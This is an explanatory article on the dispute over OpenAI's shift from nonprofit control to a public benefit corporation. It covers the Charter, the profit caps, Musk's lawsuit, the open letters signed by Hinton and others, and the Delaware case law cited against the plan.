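# Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the dispute over OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

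## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the two scientists, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit arm in 2019, and in December 2024 announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of that arm. Former employees, law professors and advocacy groups asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the scientists whose research made systems like ChatGPT possible. Hinton signed open letters about the restructuring, and Bengio criticised it in an interview. In October 2025 the two attorneys general let a revised version go ahead. Under it the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and, according to OpenAI, started with 26% of the company's stock. Both sides argued largely from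 promises OpenAI had made between 2015 and 2019.

### Why OpenAI began as a nonprofit

In 2015 the leading AI laboratory was DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. That May Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while its staff earned start-up-like pay. The email later became a court exhibit. Not for Private Gain, an April 2025 open letter from critics to the two attorneys general, cites it as evidence of the founders' motives.

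Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several colleagues launched the organisation that December. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and promised to share any patents with the world. Its backers committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The nonprofit form also helped with hiring. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in Chicago Booth Review's podcast episode on the case, *Profit or Purpose* (2025), that Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers at well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

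A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. The law instead ties its assets and directors to the charitable purpose stated in its articles of incorporation. OpenAI's articles, as amended in April 2020, state the purpose as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and exclude "the private gain of any person". Building the technology is one way to serve that purpose but is not the purpose itself. Brockman made this point in a 2019 interview when he said that OpenAI's goal was not to be the one to build it.

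### The Charter and its promise to stop competing

OpenAI explained how it would pursue this purpose in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI says it will try to build AGI, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. It also says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning a legal duty to act for humanity's benefit.

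The Charter's most unusual passage is the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. Such a promise is hard to reconcile with a company that exists to beat its competitors, although OpenAI alone would have decided whether a rival qualified.

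A charter alone is weaker than articles of incorporation, but OpenAI's Charter gained contractual force through the operating agreement of its for-profit arm. A follow-up letter to Not for Private Gain pointed out that this agreement required the arm to advance the mission and the Charter above all else.

It is unclear whether the commitment still stands. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out new operating principles on 26 April 2026 and did not repeat it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, read the omission as the end of the promise, which goes a little further than the evidence. Altman still expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI efforts on safety problems before going further. On 27 April, Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the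 Charter's text unchanged since at least March 2019, and OpenAI had not publicly withdrawn the promise.

### The 2019 structure

Donations did not cover the cost of the computers. OpenAI (2024) says it raised $137 million in cash as a nonprofit, plus cloud-computing credits and discounts, and that by 2019 it estimated building AGI would cost about $10 billion. Talks with Musk in late 2017 about a for-profit company had already failed. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and the others refused to give any one person that much power. Musk left the board in February 2018.

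In March 2019 OpenAI announced what it called a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. The chain of control ran like this:

1. At the top stood the original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and its board of directors.
2. The nonprofit controlled a small company that acted as general partner, the partner that manages a partnership.
3. Through it, the board governed OpenAI LP, which employed most of the staff, about 100 people at the time. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no control.
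4. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion later that year, held a minority stake without votes in a further company below, OpenAI Global, LLC.

Employees and investors could hold equity, but only a minority of directors could have a financial stake at any one time (OpenAI, 2019). Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. At the launch, three of the eight directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company. Everyone who invested or took equity signed papers that opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

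Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that OpenAI had explicitly reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence covered only what came before AGI. This safeguard depended heavily on who defined AGI. Willison traces how the definition shifted. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Until then, Microsoft would keep its rights even if a system met the Charter's definition of AGI by outperforming people at most paid work. The two companies dropped the clause in April 2026.

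In 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated social aim. That legal form was already available in 2019, when someone asked Brockman on an online forum why OpenAI had not used it. Brockman answered that OpenAI needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

### How the profit cap worked

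The cap limited how much each investor could receive. For the first round, OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. If the stake's share of profits came to $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion.

Luigi Zingales, the Chicago economist who co-hosts the podcast and also signed the April 2025 letter, called the hundredfold cap on returns "almost infinite". First-round investors put in a little over $100 million, so together they could receive more than $10 billion before all of them reached the cap. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded in building AGI, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

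The hundredfold cap also applied only to the first round. As the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and in 2021 Altman put the cap at "single digits now", apparently for new investments. An eightfold cap would limit the return on a $10 million investment to $80 million, which gives the nonprofit a much better chance of receiving some of the profit.

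The same post passes on a report that would undo much of this. According to The Information and The Economist in 2023, the cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not discussed or acknowledged the change, so the claim rests on two press reports and no published document, and it is not clear whether the rise covered every investor. If it did, and if it compounded, the effect is large. Ten annual rises multiply a cap by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2:

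| Annual rises | $10 million at a 100-fold cap | $10 million at an 8-fold cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $80 million |
| Five | $2.49 billion | $199 million |
| Ten | $6.19 billion | $495 million |

If the stake that earned $5 billion in the earlier example paid out after the cap had risen ten times, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing. A cap that grows by a fifth every year still limits investors' returns if profits are enormous and early, but it protects the nonprofit less the longer the profits take to arrive.

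### Whom directors serve, and who can sue

The profit cap limited how much investors could earn. Nonprofit control, the nonprofit's legal power over the business, mattered because a charity's directors owe their duties to different people than a company's directors do.

In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case that *Not for Private Gain* relies on, Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". OpenAI's nonprofit directors could therefore consider what investors wanted only if doing so served the mission. If releasing a new model would endanger that mission, the board would have to hold it back, regardless of the effect on revenue. Chan Loui recalled former OpenAI director Helen Toner saying that the mission might at some point require shutting OpenAI down.

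The board of a PBC faces a looser test. It must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and the stated public benefit. It may well hold back the same model, but it has to weigh the lost revenue, and the law does not put the public benefit first. When the podcast's hosts asked what such an aspirational purpose amounts to, Chan Loui answered, "It's good PR." That answer understates the freedom a PBC gives directors to put the mission first, though the structure does nothing to make them do so.

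Enforcement also differs. The attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, enforces OpenAI's charitable purpose on behalf of the public, its beneficiary. In a PBC, that role falls to shareholders, who can sue over how the board balances profit against public benefit. The letter's signatories objected that shareholders have every reason to push the board towards profit. The objection is weaker if the nonprofit is itself a large shareholder, because it could then sue too, but its board would have to be willing to take its own company to court.

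Two states have authority over OpenAI. Delaware has it because OpenAI formed its nonprofit and other entities there, and the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal affairs, including whether a charity keeps to its purpose. California has it because nearly all the charitable assets are there, and state law gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. The attorneys general were Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California. According to Chan Loui, an attorney general can sue a charity's directors, remove them and probably name their replacements. Financial penalties are a weaker threat because directors usually carry insurance, and unwinding a finished restructuring would be very messy, so an attorney general who meant to act had good reason to do so before the restructuring was complete.

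### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born computer scientist at the University of Toronto, worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought they were a dead end. These programs learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. His 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the standard way to work out how much each connection contributed to an error. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and the future OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, built a network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and turned the field towards deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. Hinton then worked part-time at Google for a decade and left in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were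 30 to 50 years away or more, but he had changed his mind, partly because digital networks can copy what they learn directly to one another, which brains cannot do. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila. His work with colleagues on predicting the next word with a neural network (2003) and on "attention", a way for a network to pick out the relevant parts of a text (2014), led fairly directly to the models behind ChatGPT. Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. OpenAI named Bengio as one of five advisers when it launched. His public warnings date mainly from the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for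 at least six months. Like Hinton, Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, but now thought it might be only years away, with nobody yet knowing how to control such systems.

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Sutskever and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement proposes no remedy, which helps explain how the leaders of competing laboratories could all sign it. Hinton and Bengio's later disagreement with Altman was not about whether AI could be catastrophic.

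### The board removes Altman, November 2023

Six months after the statement, the nonprofit's board used its power over the chief executive for the first and only time. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors, Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not publicly cite a safety dispute, though press accounts described disagreements about safety and commercialisation among the causes. Legally, the dismissal worked as the 2019 structure was meant to work. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft got little notice. Microsoft then offered Altman and his allies jobs, investors pressed for his return, and 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned on 22 November. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only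 D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board, alongside the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Bethany McLean, Zingales's co-host, concluded in Chicago Booth Review's podcast that the board had turned out to be "toothless". The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft together could have left it in charge of a company with almost no employees.

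## The plan to end nonprofit control and the first challenges, June 2024 to April 2025

On 4 June 2024, less than seven months after OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, endorsed the letter.

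The signatories were concerned that AI companies knew far more than anyone else about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

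They asked companies for four commitments. A company would not forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding pay or shares they had already earned. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. It would let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

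The signatories also touched on the separate question of who owns or controls a company. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and said they did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". They did not name OpenAI, though most of them knew its unusual structure from the inside. Calling such structures insufficient is a fairly mild criticism, and it is compatible with Hinton's later defence of OpenAI's structure.

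### What OpenAI proposed in December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but, given how much capital it now needed, required conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness". It planned to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and OpenAI's mission as the stated public benefit.

The PBC would run and control the business. The nonprofit would give up control and instead hold shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would hire its own leadership and staff and pursue charitable work in sectors such as health care, education and science. OpenAI expected the shares to make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

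The main attraction for investors was that ordinary stock has no cap on returns. A first-round investor whose $10 million stake earned $5 billion would keep all of it, rather than the $1 billion allowed under the cap, and the nonprofit would gain only through its own shares. Under the existing structure, investors also had no claim on the financial benefits of AGI, and Fortune (2024) expected that to change along with the limits on returns.

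OpenAI's main reason for the change was that it needed more money. Its 2019 estimate of $10 billion looked small by 2024, when major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI also objected that the existing structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of the people financing the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the company. OpenAI had itself designed the structure in 2019 so that the board could not weigh investors' interests for their own sake.

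A vaguer passage, in which OpenAI wrote that it had learned to think of its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system", may matter more. If AGI arrives gradually, through a long series of products, there may be no single decision for a nonprofit board to control, and a rich foundation might do more good by paying for useful applications of AI. But if a few decisions about the first such systems matter more than everything that follows, giving up control over them is a very large loss. OpenAI stated the gradual view without really arguing for it.

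The plan also did not specify how large the nonprofit's stake would be or how many votes it would carry. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, called the missing voting rules one of several "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He feared that having a well-funded nonprofit alongside it would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company". Not For Private Gain, the critics' group behind the April 2025 letter, later pointed out that the nonprofit's planned work had no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

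### Investors' terms and deadlines

OpenAI was losing money quickly when it made this proposal. ThePrint reported in October 2024 that the company expected to lose more than $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.6 billion. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that month, and the investors negotiated the right to claw back their money or renegotiate the valuation if it did not complete its restructuring within two years.

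The Japanese technology investor SoftBank then set a much earlier deadline. On 31 March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion, and planned for co-investors to provide $10 billion of that. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), $10 billion would be paid in April and up to $30 billion in December, but the second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" in time.

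| | October 2024 round | March 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $6.6 billion | Up to $40 billion |
| Valuation of OpenAI | $157 billion | $300 billion, including the full new investment |
| Deadline for restructuring | October 2026 | End of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026 |
| If OpenAI missed it | Investors could reclaim their money or renegotiate the valuation | The total fell to $20 billion |

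A company's waterfall is the set of rules for who gets paid, in what order and up to what limit. Recapitalising OpenAI's waterfall meant, in practice, replacing the capped claims with ordinary shares. SoftBank's public terms did not mention nonprofit control, so if the published wording is complete, OpenAI could have met the condition by removing the caps and leaving the nonprofit in charge. Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025) describes the condition more broadly, as a transition to a for-profit company.

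The deadlines support OpenAI's claim that large investors would no longer accept the old terms. But OpenAI agreed to the deadlines before either attorney general had accepted the plan, so a long review could cost it $20 billion, nearly four times its expected loss for 2024.

### Demands for fair payment

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen first wrote to California Attorney General Rob Bonta on 9 January 2024, almost a year before OpenAI published its plan. Public Citizen (2024) described the events of November 2023 as a fight between the nonprofit and the business, which the business had won. It pointed out that the employees who threatened to resign had a planned sale of their own shares at stake, and that Microsoft gained an observer's seat on OpenAI's board.

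Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, admitted that OpenAI's new arrangements were not completely clear from the outside. He asked Bonta to investigate whether the for-profit company was now effectively in control and, if so, to seek to dissolve the nonprofit and move its assets to another charity. Public Citizen also sent letters to Delaware's attorney general, according to The Markup (2025).

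California had dealt with a similar case in the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, transferred its assets to a for-profit subsidiary. The state made sure that more than $3.2 billion went to health-care foundations. OpenAI's nonprofit was harder to value, because it reported only about $18.5 million in assets of its own, while investors valued the company it controlled at $86 billion or more.

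Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit's interest was worth much more than its percentage stake in the company. Buyers normally pay a premium for control, and the nonprofit had complete control. A buyer would be free to run the company for profit, which could make it far more valuable. The nonprofit also had a right to all profits above investors' caps, which the company's valuation at the time probably did not fully reflect.

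In its third letter to California, announced in *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, Public Citizen added that OpenAI's safety leaders had left and that its board had not known about the release of ChatGPT. After reports of a restructuring appeared, Public Citizen wrote to both attorneys general, calling for at least $30 billion, about 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, to go to an independent charity for AI safety and access. Weissman wanted the charity to be independent because he did not trust the existing board to bargain against a company whose interests it had so often followed.

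The less control the nonprofit had in practice, the harder it is to argue that its control was worth a lot of money. But it did have a legal right to control OpenAI, and investors who wanted to be free of that right had good reason to pay.

More than 50 California labour and nonprofit organisations petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025) reports that they accused OpenAI of failing to protect its charitable assets and letting private investors profit from them. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, said the groups wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent charity at the end of the process, but did not object to conversions as such.

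OpenAI replied that it was not selling the nonprofit but "doubling down on its work", and that it had set up a commission to hear from community organisations. This reply did not address the price or independence. In a longer answer to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had breached a charitable trust or violated its tax-exempt status, and rejected the sweeping remedies the petitioners wanted.

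Bonta's office was already investigating. In December 2024 one of his deputies, Christopher Lamerdin, had reminded OpenAI that its articles "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to its charitable purpose. The same month, Jennings said in a brief filed in Musk's lawsuit that her office would scrutinise any restructuring. The clause Lamerdin cited rules out giving the assets away, but it does not settle whether a charity may sell its control at a fair price and spend the proceeds on the same purpose.

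A California bill, AB 501, would have blocked the conversion, but its sponsor, Diane Papan, replaced the text with provisions on aircraft liens. Her office told KQED that the policy was complex and needed more time. The AI researcher Gary Marcus suspected that OpenAI's lobbyists were responsible but offered no direct evidence.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a federal court in California on 5 August 2024. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant and his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff. His central claim was that Altman and Brockman had obtained his donations, more than $44 million, by promising to run OpenAI as a charity. In counterclaims in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said he had pledged $1 billion.

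Musk was in an awkward position to defend the nonprofit. His company xAI competed directly with OpenAI, and he had founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, the same legal form that OpenAI now wanted.

A full trial was years away, so Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would halt the restructuring in the meantime. A plaintiff normally has to show that they are likely to win at trial, that they would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship is in their favour, and that the order would benefit the public interest. Because of the last requirement, people with no stake in Musk's dispute could also offer the judge relevant arguments.

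### Encode's brief and Hinton's statement

On the day OpenAI announced its plan, Encode, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for AI safety laws, asked to submit an amicus brief, a court submission by someone who is not a party to the case. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's request that would stop the restructuring. Musk's side agreed to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

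Encode first addressed the directors' duties. Under Delaware's PBC statute, directors balance the public benefit against profit and owe the public no duty because of that benefit. Encode argued that OpenAI's declared duty to humanity would therefore "evaporate", even if the new company kept the same mission.

Encode also asked how a company that had to seek a return for its investors could legally honour the stop-and-assist commitment, though a PBC's directors may give considerable weight to the public benefit. Encode had a stronger argument about a less familiar safeguard, the board's power to cancel equity. In an October 2022 text message that OpenAI itself had published, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Holders of conventional stock would be unlikely to accept such a power, and OpenAI had proposed nothing to replace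 it.

Public Citizen and the California petitioners were willing to let the nonprofit sell control for a fair price, but Encode called control over AGI a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. It cited OpenAI's own statements as evidence. Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once", and OpenAI had warned investors that nobody could be sure what role money would play after AGI. If those predictions hold, a large endowment is poor compensation for losing a say over the technology. But if AGI is instead the continuous process that OpenAI described in its December announcement, control over it looks more like an ordinary business asset, and advisers can at least try to value it.

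On 29 December Encode (2024) published statements of support from Hinton and Russell. Hinton said that OpenAI was founded as an explicitly safety-focused nonprofit, made safety promises in its Charter, and received numerous tax and other benefits from its nonprofit status. He argued that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field.

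Hinton's argument here was about keeping promises, and about what other AI companies would learn if OpenAI broke its own without consequence. He did not claim that a nonprofit board would build safer AI than a PBC would. Russell went further, saying the board was giving up its ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it the board's own reason for existing. Bengio, who had endorsed the June letter with them, did not contribute a statement.

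Hinton did not say how much the tax benefits were worth. Besides its $137 million in cash donations, OpenAI has reported at least $100 million in cloud credits and discounts. The tax that donors saved can only be a fraction of that total, and is very little compared with the company's $157 billion valuation. Hinton's argument is stronger if it rests on the condition for tax exemption, that a charity dedicate its assets permanently to its purpose.

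### The ruling of March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she dealt quickly with the claims that had little to do with OpenAI's charitable purpose. xAI accused OpenAI and Microsoft of telling investors not to fund competitors, but it relied mainly on three newspaper articles and had raised more than $11 billion. Musk's side also complained that a Microsoft director had sat on OpenAI's board and that a Microsoft employee had attended it as a non-voting observer, but both had given up those seats before he asked for the injunction. A self-dealing claim failed because, under California law, only a charity's current insiders, the attorney general and people the attorney general has authorised can bring one.

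The charitable claim was a closer call. It depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, meaning a legal obligation to use the money for the purpose he intended. There was no contract or gift agreement, but Musk pointed to emails, including one from September 2017 in which he refused to keep funding OpenAI without a firm commitment that it would stay a nonprofit. Altman had replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. She called his chances of success "a toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction.

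Much of her remaining reasoning favoured the critics. She accepted, for the purposes of this motion, that Musk had the right to bring the claim as a donor. She wrote that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and the balance of hardship would favour Musk because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm". Hinton had made a similar point about tax benefits, but Musk's lawyers had argued this too, and the judge cited neither Hinton nor Encode.

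All of this depended on whether a charitable trust existed, a question the judge left for trial. She offered to try the charitable claim in autumn 2025 because the full case probably would not be ready before 2027 or 2028. By mid-April 2025, a jury trial was scheduled for spring 2026, and a verdict followed that year.

On 10 February 2025 a group of buyers led by Musk offered $97.375 billion for all of the nonprofit's assets. Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm, though her decision did not depend on it. The bid was useful to those who wanted fair payment for the assets, because it was more than three times Public Citizen's minimum. However, it was not a neutral valuation, since it came from a competitor in the middle of a lawsuit.

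### The former employees' brief and California's refusal

On 11 April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file their own amicus brief, which the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig submitted for them. They argued mainly that removing the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) reports that they also argued the change would betray the employees and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments. Former staff were well placed to make this argument because OpenAI had used its nonprofit mission in recruiting.

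OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that other AI labs also used the PBC structure, including xAI and Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. This did not address the twelve's objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control even if it continued to exist. Unlike OpenAI, neither Anthropic nor xAI had started as a charity.

Gonzalez Rogers had accepted Encode's brief, but she later rejected the former employees' brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she then had to resolve. She did not decide whether the former employees were right about OpenAI's mission.

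Musk had also asked Bonta for permission to sue in California's name, as a relator. Bonta's office refused on 14 April. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the letter from Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general. She wrote that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome, whereas Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use". Musk's lawyer answered that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed unchanged, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

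Noble's objection to Musk as a plaintiff did not amount to approval of the restructuring. Bonta's office was still reviewing the plan. Three days later, Hinton and other critics wrote directly to Bonta and Jennings.

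## The April 2025 letter to the attorneys general

Musk had asked a court to stop the restructuring, while Public Citizen and the California petitioners mostly wanted a fair price for the nonprofit's assets. On 17 April 2025 another group of critics sent Bonta and Jennings a letter, Not for Private Gain, which they published on 23 April. They asked the two attorneys general to use their own powers, independently of Musk's lawsuit, and to keep the nonprofit in control however much anyone offered for it.

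### Who wrote and signed the letter

Three people wrote most of the 25-page letter, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely's article *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* in Obsolete. Page Hedley, a lawyer, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018. Sunny Gandhi worked for Encode, which had filed the first amicus brief against the restructuring plan. Tyler Whitmer had founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

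The published list contains 35 people and two organisations. Ten of the people, counting Hedley, had worked at OpenAI. Goldman (2025) noted in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that five of them had also joined the former employees' court brief earlier that month. Lessig, who had submitted that brief, also signed the letter. Most of the academics came from law or economics rather than computer science, which suits a letter about directors' duties. The other signatories came mainly from advocacy groups.

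Three signatories had won Nobel Prizes: Hinton in physics, and Oliver Hart of Harvard and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia in economics. Hart won his for work on contract theory, which deals partly with who should have the right to decide when something happens that a contract doesn't cover. OpenAI's situation is similar, since nobody could write down in advance what a company should do with AGI. In a statement accompanying the letter, Hart called the proposed change of governance "dangerous". Hinton also added a statement. Bengio did not sign, although SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) counted him among the signatories.

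Hedley said in the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025) that some of the signatories supported Musk's lawsuit, while others were "understandably cynical" because Musk ran a rival company.

### From OpenAI's purpose to a breach of duty

The central argument of Not for Private Gain has four steps:

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only a means to that end.
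2. Whoever builds AGI is in the best position to make it safe and share its benefits, so controlling the builder serves the purpose.
3. A charity's directors must advance its purpose and may not do anything that clearly threatens it.
4. Handing control to a PBC would be such a threat, so the directors have no power to do it.

The first step relies on the plain wording of the articles. The signatories also quoted Altman and Brockman at length, partly because their statements could affect how a court interprets that wording. Delaware and California courts read articles of incorporation much as they read contracts. Delaware judges consider outside evidence only if the wording is ambiguous, while California judges may also use it to decide whether a reading is reasonable. If OpenAI argued that its purpose was simply to build AGI, its founders' old interviews would count against it. In 2017, for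 example, Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because its founders never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders.

The purpose is easy to confuse with the means. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), that the mission was "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". Under that wording, almost anything that helps OpenAI build AGI also advances the mission. The signatories once made the same mistake when they described the charitable purpose as "safely developing AGI".

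OpenAI's Charter supports the second step by saying that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But this also gives OpenAI its best reply. If controlling the company matters because it is at the frontier, the nonprofit loses much of its influence once the company runs short of money and falls behind. The signatories therefore needed to show either that OpenAI could keep up without ending nonprofit control or that falling behind was better than giving up that control, and they argued both.

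### What the court decided in *Oberly v. Kirby*

The third step comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Fred M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation in 1931, and by the 1980s his grandson Fred and three of Fred's siblings were its directors. Only the foundation's "members" could elect directors. The younger Fred had been the sole member for eleven years when he secretly made his wife and four children members in 1984. His siblings found out in 1986 and tried to replace the new members, but the new members voted the siblings off the board.

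Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, joined the case on behalf of the public. He also objected to a share swap from 1985. Tax law required the foundation to cut its stake in Alleghany, a company Fred chaired, from 15% to 2%. All four of the foundation's directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock. They agreed to give the company about 1.1 million of its own shares in return for about 2.1 million American Express shares, at market prices. Oberly thought the deal was unfair to the foundation and wanted the court to appoint enough independent directors to end the family's control.

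The judges rejected all the claims and set out the standard that the signatories used 34 years later. It goes beyond the directors' special duty to a charity's purpose by treating an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose as *ultra vires*, meaning the corporation has no legal power to take it. A footnote adds that directors' approval of such a deal would not be binding even if they had no personal interest in it.

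The signatories quoted these passages accurately but left out the sentence just before them, in which the judges wrote that a court cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's facially valid decisions, any more than it can question the business judgment of a company's directors. Much therefore depends on how the restructuring is described. A court would normally defer to the board if it was choosing between two ways of pursuing the same mission, but the board had no right to abandon that mission.

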